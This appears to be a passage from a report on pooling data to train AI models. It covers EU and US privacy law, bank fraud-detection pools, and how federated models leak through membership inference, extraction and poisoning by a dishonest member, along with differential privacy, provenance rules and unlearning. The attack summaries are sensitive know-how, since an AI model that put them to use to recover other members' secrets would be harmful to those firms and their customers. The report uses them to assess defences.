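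Companies with a legitimate interest could then train AI on personal data without consent, even if they had not pseudonymised it, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. People could object to this. The Council dropped the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data but added standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

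The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its October 2026 statement on the vote, noyb argues that the text would presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. It is correct about one safeguard, the right to object, which already applies whenever a firm relies on legitimate interest. Rudl's account suggests that more of the current test would survive than noyb implies, because the legal ground would still be the GDPR's general article on lawful processing.

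Supporters want clearer permission to train. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends the new legal ground for training and an exception for sensitive data that appears in training material by accident. The exception would especially help firms that pool emails and support tickets.

None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had raised objections to the AI article before the vote. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators also disagree: Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla wants real deregulation. They are working through more than 1,500 amendments, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, before talks with the Council begin. Firms that start pooling data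 now should plan for the existing rules.

Even under the Council's text, firms that pool data would apparently have to inform people and handle their objections. The sofa buyer might lose her best argument against the vendor's legal basis, but she could still complain that nobody had informed her.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as breaking a privacy promise. In February 2024, it warned that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow the use of customers' existing data for AI training.

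The FTC had taken this view of retroactive changes for twenty years. In 2004, it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then changed its policy to allow it. In 2023, the genetic-testing company 1Health.io settled claims that it had expanded the range of companies that might receive customers' data without properly telling people who had already supplied it. A vendor that adds old customer records to a shared training set would be doing something similar, although neither case concerned AI.

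This approach mainly protects people against broken promises. A vendor whose terms clearly allowed shared training from the start is in a much stronger position, even if hardly anyone read those terms.

About twenty states have general privacy laws. California's rules let a service provider use a client's customer data to improve its own services, within limits. In the regulations' example, an email-marketing company may study how people respond to one client's emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's advertising. Many vendor pools could fit the permitted use in this example.

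Maryland's stricter law limits the collection of personal data to what a firm reasonably needs for a product or service the customer requested. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required firms covered by its law to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Most state laws don't cover people acting for a business, but California's does.

Health and financial data have separate federal rules:

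- Hospitals and insurers can use identifiable patient data for their own operations, and a contractor may combine several hospitals' data for analyses that serve those hospitals' operations. Training a product for sale to others generally requires patients' permission or the removal of identifying details. These limits cover use as well as disclosure, so training locally does not avoid them.
- Banks generally have to offer customers an opt-out before sharing their private information with unrelated companies. The rule has exceptions, including one for preventing fraud. Under another law, banks that notify the Treasury may share information with one another about suspected money laundering.

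A bank may not need customers' consent to pool their payment data for fraud detection, but it would have to let them opt out if it pooled the same data for marketing.

### Consent or less data

Privacy groups want firms to use less data as well as ask for consent more often. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC, 2026), sent to the US antitrust agencies for their guidance on collaborations, recommends that firms collect, use and transfer only the personal data they reasonably need to provide a product or service to the customer. It also recommends banning most secondary uses. EPIC argues that people expect the company they deal with to hold their data, but not to pass it to a company they have never heard of.

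EPIC also wants people to be able to withdraw access from either side of a collaboration and have their data deleted.

The main objection to opt-in consent is that it gives the pool less data and a distorted sample. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters. If 60 percent of the honest customers agree but only 10 percent of the fraudsters do, the pool gets 59,400 honest records and 100 fraudulent ones. The fraud rate in the data falls from 1 percent to about 0.17 percent. The model has a tenth as many fraudulent records to learn from, and the cleverest fraudsters would presumably be the least likely to be among them.

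This argument against opt-in is good for fraud detection but poor for most other pools. A model that predicts which sales will close can work without data from some customers, and customers don't refuse to take part in order to hide a crime. Its developer can also correct for some differences between the people who agree and those who do not. The drawbacks of asking are mostly lower accuracy or slower growth, and the vendor could reduce them by offering a discount to firms that opt in.

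The objection does not count against data minimisation either, because a fraud pool can include every customer and still leave out names, payment messages and any data older than it needs. A pool could also take the steps that the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommends for data from websites: considering artificial data before personal data, setting precise criteria for collection and filtering out unneeded categories.

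It seems reasonable to require opt-in consent where the model mainly improves a product, and to allow pooling without consent where asking would defeat an important purpose. Pooling without consent should be subject to tighter limits. For example, if a bank joins a pool to stop fraud, no member of the pool should later use the model to set loan prices or choose whom to advertise to.

### Banks as the hard case

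Banks have the strongest reason to pool data without consent, and their records are some of the most revealing. A person's payments can show where she lives, which clinic she visits and which political party she supports.

Money laundering is hard to detect from inside one bank. A criminal might move €9,000 from bank A to bank B, split it among three accounts at bank C and withdraw it at bank D. Each bank sees an ordinary payment, and the pattern appears only when someone connects the payments.

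Five Dutch banks, including ABN AMRO, ING and Rabobank, set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands in 2020 to look for such patterns. They sent it coded payment data, initially about business customers, and it alerted them to unusual combinations. Its staff developed detection models on the combined data, so it was at least close to a data pool in the sense used here.

In 2022, the Dutch data-protection authority warned that the government's proposed law to extend joint monitoring would amount to mass surveillance. The banks later began to wind the scheme down because of a new EU regulation on money laundering. From July 2027, that regulation will let banks share information in partnerships, but mainly about customers who pose, or may pose, a higher risk.

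Singapore took a narrower approach with COSMIC, a platform that its central bank launched in April 2024 with six large banks. The banks focus on risks such as shell companies and the misuse of trade finance. A bank may share a customer's details only if the customer shows defined warning signs, and the law lets it do so without the customer's consent. Banks use COSMIC to exchange information about particular cases, and the platform is not known to train a shared model.

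| | Transaction Monitoring Netherlands | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data banks share | Initially all business customers of the member banks | Customers who show defined warning signs |
| When banks share it | Before anyone suspects the customer | After a bank has grounds for concern |
| Does it train a shared model? | It developed detection models on combined data | Not as far as is known |
| Main weakness | Most of the people and firms it monitors are innocent | It can miss patterns that look normal to every bank |

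COSMIC is easier to defend on data minimisation, but it would probably miss the €9,000 unless one of the four banks had already become suspicious. Federated learning would not fully solve this problem, because ordinary federated averaging learns from patterns within each bank's records, and no single bank holds the whole chain of payments. The banks would need a method that links transactions across banks, which brings back much of the privacy risk.

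Mistakes are also a serious concern because criminals are rare. Suppose a shared model checks a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. If it catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else, it flags 800 criminals and 4,995 innocent customers. About 86 percent of the people it flags are innocent, and several banks might close their accounts because of the same score.

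The EU's GDPR restricts automated decisions that seriously affect people. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank pool should therefore have someone investigate each flag before a bank closes an account, and that person needs the time and authority to disagree with the model.

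Customers can do little to correct an error they don't know about. Banks generally may not tell a customer that they have reported her for suspected money laundering, because a real criminal would move the money if warned. An independent body would have to check a sample of the model's flags on customers' behalf, to see how many proved wrong and whether the model flags some groups more often than others.

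## What a jointly trained model can reveal about its members' data

In a federated pool, each company's files stay on its own machines, but some information about the data has to leave, or the other members would gain nothing from it. Operators often promise that data never leaves its owner, which is true only of the files. Apheris, for example, advertises its drug-company network with the words "Data never leaves".

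Joint training can reveal information about a member's data in three ways. The updates a member sends during training depend on that member's records. The finished model may respond differently to records it was trained on than to other records. If the model is unusually good at one subject, that may indicate what a member has been working on.

### Three kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs |
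|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether the pool trained on a particular record | The record itself, the model's answers or updates, and often similar data for comparison |
| Reconstruction | The contents of an unknown record, worked out from updates | One member's update, or the total of very few, and the model's weights at the time |
| Extraction | Text or other data that the model has memorised | Use of the model, and usually some idea of what surrounds the secret |

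Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker must already have the record. If a hospital pool contains only patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record is in it also learns his diagnosis. Similarly, a drug company that learns a rival has tested a molecule has reason to think the rival is working on it.

### Leaks during training

In *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) measured this risk for MELLODDY, the earlier ten-company drug project. They divided public data among ten imaginary companies and tried to find out which molecules the companies had used.

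The model received each molecule as a list of 32,000 features, and a typical molecule has fewer than 70 of them. Training on a molecule mainly changes the weights connected to its own features, so the update weakly indicates which molecules were used. From the sum of all ten companies' updates in one round, an attacker could tell with 82 percent accuracy whether a given molecule was in that round's training data, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the finished model, the accuracy was 62 percent. An attacker who sees one company's update by itself is right over 90 percent of the time, according to Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*.

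The attack's 82 percent accuracy overstates its usefulness to a rival. The attack flagged every molecule the companies had used, but also about 35 percent of those they had not. If a rival tested 10,000 molecules, ten of which the companies had used, the attack would flag those ten and about 3,500 others. Repeating the test over many rounds might remove some of these false alarms.

The OpenFold3 project probably leaked less in this way. MELLODDY's members sent an update after every training step, while the OpenFold3 companies trained on 80 batches between exchanges. Pejo and colleagues found that larger batches weaken the attack because each molecule has less influence on the update. Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on OpenFold3.

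### Leaks from the finished model

An attacker can learn something about a finished model's training data just by using the model. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2024), a study led from AstraZeneca, tested this on models trained to predict properties of molecules. The attacker could submit molecules and see the model's scores, but not its weights.

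One model predicted whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. An attacker identified 23 of the model's 859 training molecules without wrongly flagging any others, while guessing would have found about two. Combining two attacks raised the number to 53.

Of those 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer class, those that cannot enter the brain. This is a concern for drug companies because in many screening tests the rare results are the molecules that work. But models trained on more data leaked less. With the two largest data sets, of about 49,000 and 138,000 molecules, the attacker did no better than chance against models that represented each molecule as a network of atoms and bonds.

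These models were not federated, but members of a pool could attack a shared model in the same way. They are well placed to do so because the attack works best with data similar to the training data.

A contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, tested a small federated pool in which four members each trained a model to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack by a dishonest server that is helped by one member and can query each member's model separately. The attacker had to decide which member, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. It was right 53 percent of the time, about twice the rate for guessing.

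The test favoured the attacker. The members had very few records, and each trained for 100 passes through its data, which encourages a model to memorise. Large firms' models should leak less, and secure aggregation would have hidden the separate models from the server.

Language models carry a greater risk because they can repeat their training text word for word. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that even simple methods could extract training data from a jointly trained model, and that larger models leaked more.

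In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary member that gets no help from the server. In tests on Gemma, Llama-2, GPT-2 and BERT, the attacker recovered up to 63 percent of other members' sensitive text, such as phone numbers and passwords, and up to 71 percent when it also tampered with its own updates during training.

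The attacker had three guesses for each item and knew the standard wording around it, such as the start of an automated email containing a login code. Firms in the same industry may well know each other's standard wording. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) simulates a pool of five members with Chinese legal documents, where the attacker takes such phrases from its own files.

Rashid and colleagues also found that versions of the model from the middle of training leaked more than the final one. This matters because members of a federated pool normally receive every version. However, the server in these tests chose only some members for each round, so the model partly forgot a member's data between the rounds that member took part in. The difference may be smaller in a consortium where every member takes part in every round.

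The highest success rates come from *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), which simulated a pool of ten members, one of them dishonest. That member never saw the others' data, but it made the shared model reveal between 83 and 100 percent of the 100 secrets it targeted. The attack worked on every model tested, all from the GPT-2 and Llama families. The model's scores on six standard benchmarks barely changed, so the other members would probably not have noticed the attack.

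This result undermines an assumption behind MELLODDY's safety analysis. Oldenhof and colleagues considered only members that follow the rules but are curious about other members' data. They argued that a member has no real reason to sabotage training, because it also needs a good model. That may be true of drug models, but a member of a language-model pool could apparently steal secrets and still get a good model.

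### Clues from what the model does well

A rival can learn something valuable without identifying any individual record. Apheris points out that public models are less accurate on proteins that public data barely covers. If a joint model is very accurate on one of these proteins, some member has probably contributed structures of it. Each member knows its own data, so a member of a five-company pool has only four companies to suspect, and their patents and publications may narrow the list further.

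Pejo and colleagues gave their highest severity rating to the risk that a firm could discover a rival's unpublished targets. They did not test how likely this was, and nobody else appears to have measured it.

The clue is not very reliable, because the OpenFold3 model's unplanned gain on protein complexes suggests that an improvement on one protein could come from data on others. A rival also needs some measurements of its own to tell whether the model's predictions are right. The companies most likely to have them are already working on the same protein, and these are also the competitors a member would least want to find out.

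### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

Secure aggregation shows the operator only the total of the members' updates, so it blocks the easiest attack, which targets a single member's update. It does not hide what the total reveals or protect the finished model.

Revealing only the total of the members' updates also fails to protect a member if all the others work together. Suppose three members' updates to one weight are 3, 5 and 10, so the total is 18. If the first two members tell each other their numbers, they can subtract 8 from 18 and learn that the third sent 10. They can do the same for every weight without breaking any encryption. In a pool of five, four members would have to cooperate to expose the fifth.

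A member's departure can also reveal which data it contributed. Pejo and colleagues simulated an attacker who tested for one molecule during every pass through the data. The test was positive in 26 of 30 passes before a company left and in none of the 30 passes afterwards. If the departure had made no difference, the chance of such a result would have been about 4 in 10 trillion. The attacker could therefore be confident that the molecule belonged to the company that had left.

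Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. This would make it harder to tell whose data had gone, but also harder for a dissatisfied member to leave.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from a result, even with attacks that nobody has invented yet. During training, the members cap the influence of each record and add random noise, so that the model would probably have turned out much the same without any particular record. The formal condition is

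P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the training procedure, including the random noise.
- D and D′ are any two data sets that differ in one record.
- S is any set of possible results, and P[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that training on D produces one of them.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can be with one data set than with the other. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The number e is about 2.718.
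- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. In the NIST contest it was 1 in 100,000.

Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an observer thinks there is an even chance that the pool used a certain record. Using the record can make anything the observer then sees at most 2.72 times as likely. The odds that the pool used it can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73 percent.

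The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. At ε = 10, the same observer could in theory become 99.995 percent certain. Actual attacks may do much worse than this limit, as the NIST contest showed:

| Privacy setting | Attacker's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 53% | About 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 16–47% |

At ε = 10, the attacker did no better than guessing, but the model was nearly useless. De Carvalho Bertoli measured the model's accuracy in a separate simulation that made fewer passes through the data between exchanges than the contest did.

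Training on more data should reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy, because each record then affects the model less, but the reduction is not always enough. Pejo and colleagues trained a drug model on 295,750 records, and the noise needed for ε = 7.3 made the model worthless. A small amount of noise did not harm the model, but it gave an ε of 184,365, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. MELLODDY decided against differential privacy because the loss of accuracy was unacceptable.

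### Protecting a record or a whole member

The privacy guarantee in these tests covered single records. That may be enough for a bank customer who appears in the data once, but a drug company also wants to hide what its structures reveal together. If ε is 1 for one record and δ is 0, the guarantee for a group of 100 records weakens to ε = 100. A rival could learn that a company has studied one protein a hundred times, even though each structure is well protected.

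A pool can instead protect everything a member contributes. The formula stays the same, but D and D′ now differ in one member's entire data set, so the model must be much the same whatever data that member has.

Privacy is harder to provide in a small pool because, as Bassily and colleagues explain, it gets harder the more a result depends on one party's data. Suppose the server averages one number from each member, and each number lies between −1 and 1. One member can move the average by up to 0.4 in a pool of five, but by only up to 0.002 in a pool of 1,000.

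A standard method adds noise whose average size is the largest such change divided by ε. At ε = 1, the pool of five needs noise of about 0.4, which could easily obscure the average, while the pool of 1,000 needs only 0.002. If the server averaged 20,000 records and had to hide only one of them, noise of 0.0001 would be enough. Real training repeats the calculation for many weights over many rounds, which makes the problem worse.

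An attacker can compare the model before and after a member leaves to learn about that member's data. The only proven defence Pejo and colleagues knew of was to hide all of the member's data, which with five equal members is a fifth of what the model learns from. They did not try it, because protecting single records had already ruined their model.

### How well the drug companies have tested their pools

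The security firm Cirosec audited MELLODDY's platform. Each company's own experts then reviewed the findings, and at least three companies had to check every later change to the code. This is good evidence that the platform was hard to break into. But a member can carry out membership inference without breaking in, using updates and models it receives legitimately. Pejo and colleagues tested for such leaks on public data, so their figures are only a rough guide to how much the real model revealed.

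*MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper, says in its subtitle that the companies benefited "without compromising proprietary information". The project's privacy researchers, Pejó, Remeli and Ács, made a more modest claim in *Privacy @ MELLODDY*. They described the main aim as making it difficult to link a training record to a particular company, and accepted that an attacker might still learn that some company in the pool had used the record.

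Apheris says its own simulated attacks confirm that the network's models "do not leak sensitive information". It does not appear to have published which attacks it tried, what access the attacker had or how often the attacks succeeded.

Even a careful test cannot confirm that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed where an earlier one failed. In a test on one member's model from the NIST contest, at ε = 200, a version of a well-known attack found none of 13 training records when allowed at most one false alarm. De Carvalho Bertoli's new attack found four. The numbers are small, but an auditor who had tried only the older attack would have judged the model safe.

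Members should ask for results from several attacks, including attacks by another member that has kept every version of the model. They should also ask how many records the attacker can identify with almost no false alarms, and whether rare records are easier to identify, because an average accuracy figure could hide a serious leak of the few molecules that matter most.

### Which promises the evidence supports

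| Promise | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "Your files stay on your machines" | Yes, in a federated pool |
| "The operator cannot see your update" | Yes, with secure aggregation, unless all the other members help the operator |
| "Nobody can link a record to your company" | Mostly, if the pool uses secure aggregation, its membership stays fixed, members do not collude and the record itself does not identify the company |
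| "The model reveals nothing about your data" | No |
| "Nobody can recover customers' details from the model" | Not for language models, unless members remove those details first or use strong differential privacy |

For a large drug consortium with a fixed membership, the remaining risk seems modest compared with the gain in accuracy. The attacks on drug models mostly confirm guesses about molecules the attacker already has in mind, and they work less well on large data sets. A company with a few very valuable molecules should still keep them out of the pool.

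Pools of emails, support tickets or medical notes need more caution, because a dishonest member may be able to recover other members' secrets. Members should remove passwords, account numbers and similar details before training, since a model cannot memorise text that is not in its training data. Automatic filters will miss some, so a firm should not promise its customers that nothing can leak. It can honestly say that it does not send their records to other firms, but that a model trained on those records could reveal some of their contents.

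## Tracing and removing data in a pool

When a jointly trained model makes a serious mistake, or a member turns out to have had no right to its data, the other members need to know where each record came from and on what terms, and which member's data caused a particular behaviour. They also need a way to remove data. A pool can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a hospital might have a signed consent form for every scan it used and still have no way to remove the data of a patient who changes her mind.

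### Where the records came from

Data copied from the web often loses details such as its licence and collection method. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,800 data sets. More than 70 percent of them omitted licence information, and the licences listed had error rates above 50 percent.

A pool should be able to trace data much better because it has a known list of members. If a record looks wrong, the operator has only a few companies to ask. Each member can sign a warranty that it has the right to use its data, all members can describe their records in the same format, and the operator can log every computation run on those records.

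The OpenFold3 project shows that competitors can agree on such a format and check their own records against it without showing each other their data. But the checks Apheris describes cover the quality of the structures, not the companies' rights to use them. The omission probably mattered little here, because drug companies measure many of their structures themselves.

Rights matter more when data comes from many people. Mozilla Data Collective, a data marketplace that opened in November 2025, lets contributors set their own terms, such as requiring payment, allowing only research or limiting use to certain countries (Gillin, 2026, *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*). A pool could attach similar terms to each record and exclude those whose terms do not allow joint training.

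The argument that pools weaken provenance starts with data that members did not collect themselves. Suppose a clinic gives scans to a laboratory, which sells them to a data company, which licenses them to a firm, which brings them to a pool. Each party promises the next that it has the necessary rights, and each after the clinic relies on the promise it received. The pool's other members see only the firm's promise. If each of the four handovers has a 90 percent chance of passing on the patients' terms correctly, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent.

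Problems can arise even when data is shared only once. Jia and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which the UK's data regulator found that patients of the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had not been adequately informed about the use of their data by the AI company DeepMind.

Preparing data for a pool can also destroy information about its origin. A firm that converts its files to the common format may drop fields that the model does not need, including the one that records the licence. If it merges two copies of a record from different sources, it may keep the licence terms of only one.

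Adding members to a pool increases the chance that at least one lacks rights it needs. If each firm in a five-firm pool has a 95 percent chance of holding all the rights it needs, the chance that all five do is about 77 percent. In a pool of 100 firms, that chance is about 37 percent even if each firm's is 99 percent.

A pool should have better provenance than a scraped data set if its firms produced their own data. If they bought it, the provenance may only look better, because a signed warranty makes it easy to stop checking where the data came from.

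### Why the operator can't simply check

The methods that keep members' data secret also stop the operator from inspecting it. For example, if one of five firms recorded distances in the wrong unit, making all its figures ten times too large, the operator could not find the error by inspecting the data.

1. On a shared server, an engineer could open the file and see the mistake.
2. In a federated pool, the file stays with the firm, but the operator can still compare the members' updates. If four firms change a weight by about 2 and the fifth changes it by 20, the operator knows whom to ask.
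3. Separate updates can reveal members' data, so the pool adds secure aggregation. The operator now sees only the total, 28. If the usual total is about 10, it can tell that something is wrong, but not which firm is responsible.
4. The operator could repeat the round without the fifth firm and get a total of 8. Subtracting 8 from 28 identifies the culprit, but it also reveals that firm's update, which secure aggregation was supposed to hide.

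The operator can still test the combined model after each round and reject a bad result. But many mistakes, such as wrong labels on a few hundred records, barely change the total or the test score. A record that a firm obtained unlawfully may also be accurate, and then no test of the model would reveal the problem.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is for every member to run the same checking program on its own records and report only the results. The program can find missing fields, impossible values and duplicates. It can also check that each record has a licence entry, but not that the entry is true. Members have to trust each other to run the program on the same data they use for training.

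A signed manifest makes it harder to switch the data later. The member runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The member signs the list of codes and gives it to the operator before training. If a dispute arises later, an inspector can recalculate the codes to check whether the files are still the same.

A competitor could use a manifest to test guesses about what a member's data contains. If each code is calculated only from a molecule's structure, the competitor can calculate the code for a molecule it suspects is there and look for it in the list. Members can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before calculating its code, or by handing over a single code for the whole list.

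The operator can check hidden updates directly with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a member show that a statement about its secret number is true without revealing the number. In the example above, every member could prove that its change to the weight lies between −5 and 5. The firm with the wrong unit could not produce this proof. But a change of 2 would pass even if the member had calculated it from stolen records. A stronger proof would show that the member had calculated its whole update correctly from the files in its manifest. For a model with hundreds of millions of weights, producing this proof would take far more computing than the training itself.

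Someone has to read the documents to confirm that patients gave consent, because a proof about numbers cannot show this. An outside auditor can read them at each firm without showing them to the other firms. The auditor can check a random sample of the records. If 1 percent of a firm's records lack proper permission, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should draw the sample from the signed manifest, so that the firm cannot present only its best files.

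A manifest and an audit together are probably the best protection for most pools. They leave secure aggregation in place and check both the rights to the data and its quality. The main drawbacks are the auditor's fees and the need to find an auditor all the members trust.

### Which member caused a behaviour

Even good records of where data came from do not show how it affected the model. The clearest way to find out whether one member's data caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. For a project like OpenFold3, testing all five companies this way would take five more training runs of almost a month each. Scoring every possible combination of members, as some of the payment schemes described earlier require, would take 30 extra runs in total.

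Leaving out one member's data at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two banks both label a legitimate type of payment as fraud, the model may keep making this mistake when only one bank's data is left out, so neither bank would appear to be responsible.

Methods that use less computation estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular answer. They require access to the records or to each member's separate updates, so an operator that uses secure aggregation cannot apply them. Members could run the calculation on their own data and report the results, but this would leave the member at fault to investigate itself.

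Many pools are designed to make data hard to trace to the company that supplied it. MELLODDY's researchers wanted this for training records, but it also makes it harder to tell which company a mistake came from.

Members may have mixed feelings about better tracing. It could help a firm ask for more money if its data made the model valuable, but it could also expose the firm to a claim if its data caused harm.

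A basic training log helps trace problems without exposing anyone's data. For each round, the operator can record which members took part, which version of each manifest and program they used, and the resulting weights. If the model starts to fail after round 40 and one member replaced its data in round 39, the new data is a good place to start looking. But Jia and colleagues warn that a full history is hard to keep, because the model also depends on how developers filtered the data, which settings they chose and what happened by chance during training. Developers may also not want to reveal these details.

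### What standards and laws require

The most relevant voluntary standard comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies that develops common practices for data and AI. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the standard's eight subjects as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. In March 2025, the standards body OASIS announced a committee to develop version 1.0.0 of the standard into formal technical standards (OASIS Open, *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance Standards*, 2025). The committee's supporters included Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft.

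The CDP Institute explains that the standard requires each data set's description to name the legal entity responsible for creating the data, even if another organisation issues the data set. This would help with the clinic's scans, because the firm that brought them to the pool would have to name their original source. But the standard covers data sets, not the models trained on them. Each member would be responsible for its own descriptions, and the pool's contract would have to make them compulsory. Rivals could learn a lot from these descriptions, so members may prefer to show them only to a neutral operator or an auditor.

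Two laws require developers to publish information about training data. Both leave out many pools.

| | Which models it covers | What it requires about private data | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance standard | None directly; it describes data sets | Eight kinds of information, including source and legal rights | The firm that issues the data set |
| EU training summary | General-purpose models on the EU market | A general description, with names only if they are publicly known | The model's provider |
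| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to the public in California | Twelve kinds of information, including the data sets' sources or owners | Every developer, including one that substantially modifies the model |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. A model that only predicts protein structures or late payments is almost certainly too specialised to be covered. A shared language model, like the one Project Tapestry plans, would be covered once someone offered it in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the consortium's coordinator, but this depends on the case.

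The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about private data than about public data. A provider with commercial licences from rightsholders has to say so and state whether the data is text, images or something else. For other private data sets from third parties, it has to name only those that are already publicly known. A pool could therefore publish a complete summary without naming most of its members' data sets.

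A software vendor that trains a general-purpose model on its users' data has to say which of its services the data came from, but customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose is exempt from this requirement. A firm that changes an existing model enough to become its new provider reports only the data it added and names the original model. A reader who wants to trace all the training data has to find the summary for each earlier version.

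The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a summary follows the template, but it does not check individual works in the training data.

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries by January 2026, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It also gave a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model a transparency score of 33 percent. In response to the template's question about whether the company used public data, the document stated that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. These results predate enforcement, so practice may have improved since.

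A company can get a good score without telling outsiders much. Bria AI, which trains its image model only on licensed data, received full marks for the section on private data, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that the template requires relatively little disclosure in such cases. Most data pools would also have to disclose relatively little under the template.

California's AB 2013 is stricter as written. It applies to generative AI that a developer makes available to the public, whether free or paid. The developer has to post a summary that includes the sources or owners of its data sets, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. The law counts anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies such a system as a developer (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). Several members of a pool could therefore be responsible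 for the same model, and a member that fine-tunes it and releases its own version would need its own summary.

The law does not cover a model that members use only inside their own companies. Its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a group of hospitals could give a shared model to their doctors without publishing anything. The law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is security.

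The law's phrase "sources or owners" could require a pool to name its members, but developers have not read it so strictly. OpenAI's summary lists broad groups such as public material and data from partnerships, according to Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI is challenging the law in court, partly because it fears that rivals would learn what data to collect from even an incomplete list of sources. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. It sets no penalty, but California could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

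Neither law would help a customer find out whether a pool had used her record. She may learn from them which company to ask, and in Europe she can then use her rights under the GDPR.

### Taking data out again

The only certain way to remove a member's data is to go back to a version of the model from before the data was first used and retrain without it. For a run like OpenFold3's, four companies using 16 chips each for 30 days would need about 46,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $184,000 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Large drug companies can easily afford this, but they would have to reserve the chips for another month. For a large language model, the cost could be hundreds of times higher.

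Subtracting a member's updates from the finished model does not remove the influence of its data, because every later update was computed from a model that the member had already changed.

Suppose one weight starts at 0, and the values that best suit the data of firms A, B and C are 2, 4 and 12. In each round, every firm moves the weight halfway to its own value, and the server averages the results. The first average is 3. In the second round, A moves the weight down by 0.5, because C's first update helped push it past A's value of 2. The final average is 4.5.

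If the firms now delete C's changes and average only those of A and B, they get 1.5. If they retrain without C, they get 2.25. In that run, A moves the weight up by 0.25 in the second round instead of down by 0.5. The model made by deleting C's changes therefore still contains traces of C. With secure aggregation, the operator could delete C's changes only if C had kept them and agreed to hand them over.

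Approximate unlearning is meant to produce a model close to one retrained without the unwanted records, using much less computation. One method trains the model to perform worse on those records while continuing to train it on the others to keep it useful. In a federated pool, the departing member usually has to help because only it holds the records to be unlearned.

Tests suggest that such methods often hide information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that language models retained about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget when the unlearning methods were designed to keep the models useful. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent.

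Compressing a model can undo unlearning, probably because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and compression rounds both values to 0.5, the change disappears. Members of a pool often hold their own copies of the weights, so any of them could undo the unlearning by accident when they compress their copy.

A pool can make removal easier by planning for it. Each member can train a separate model, and the pool can combine the models' predictions. To remove a member, the others delete its model. But the separate models can't learn from one another during training, so the pool may lose much of the accuracy it was set up to gain. As a compromise, the pool can keep a shared model fixed and give each member a small add-on trained only on that member's data.

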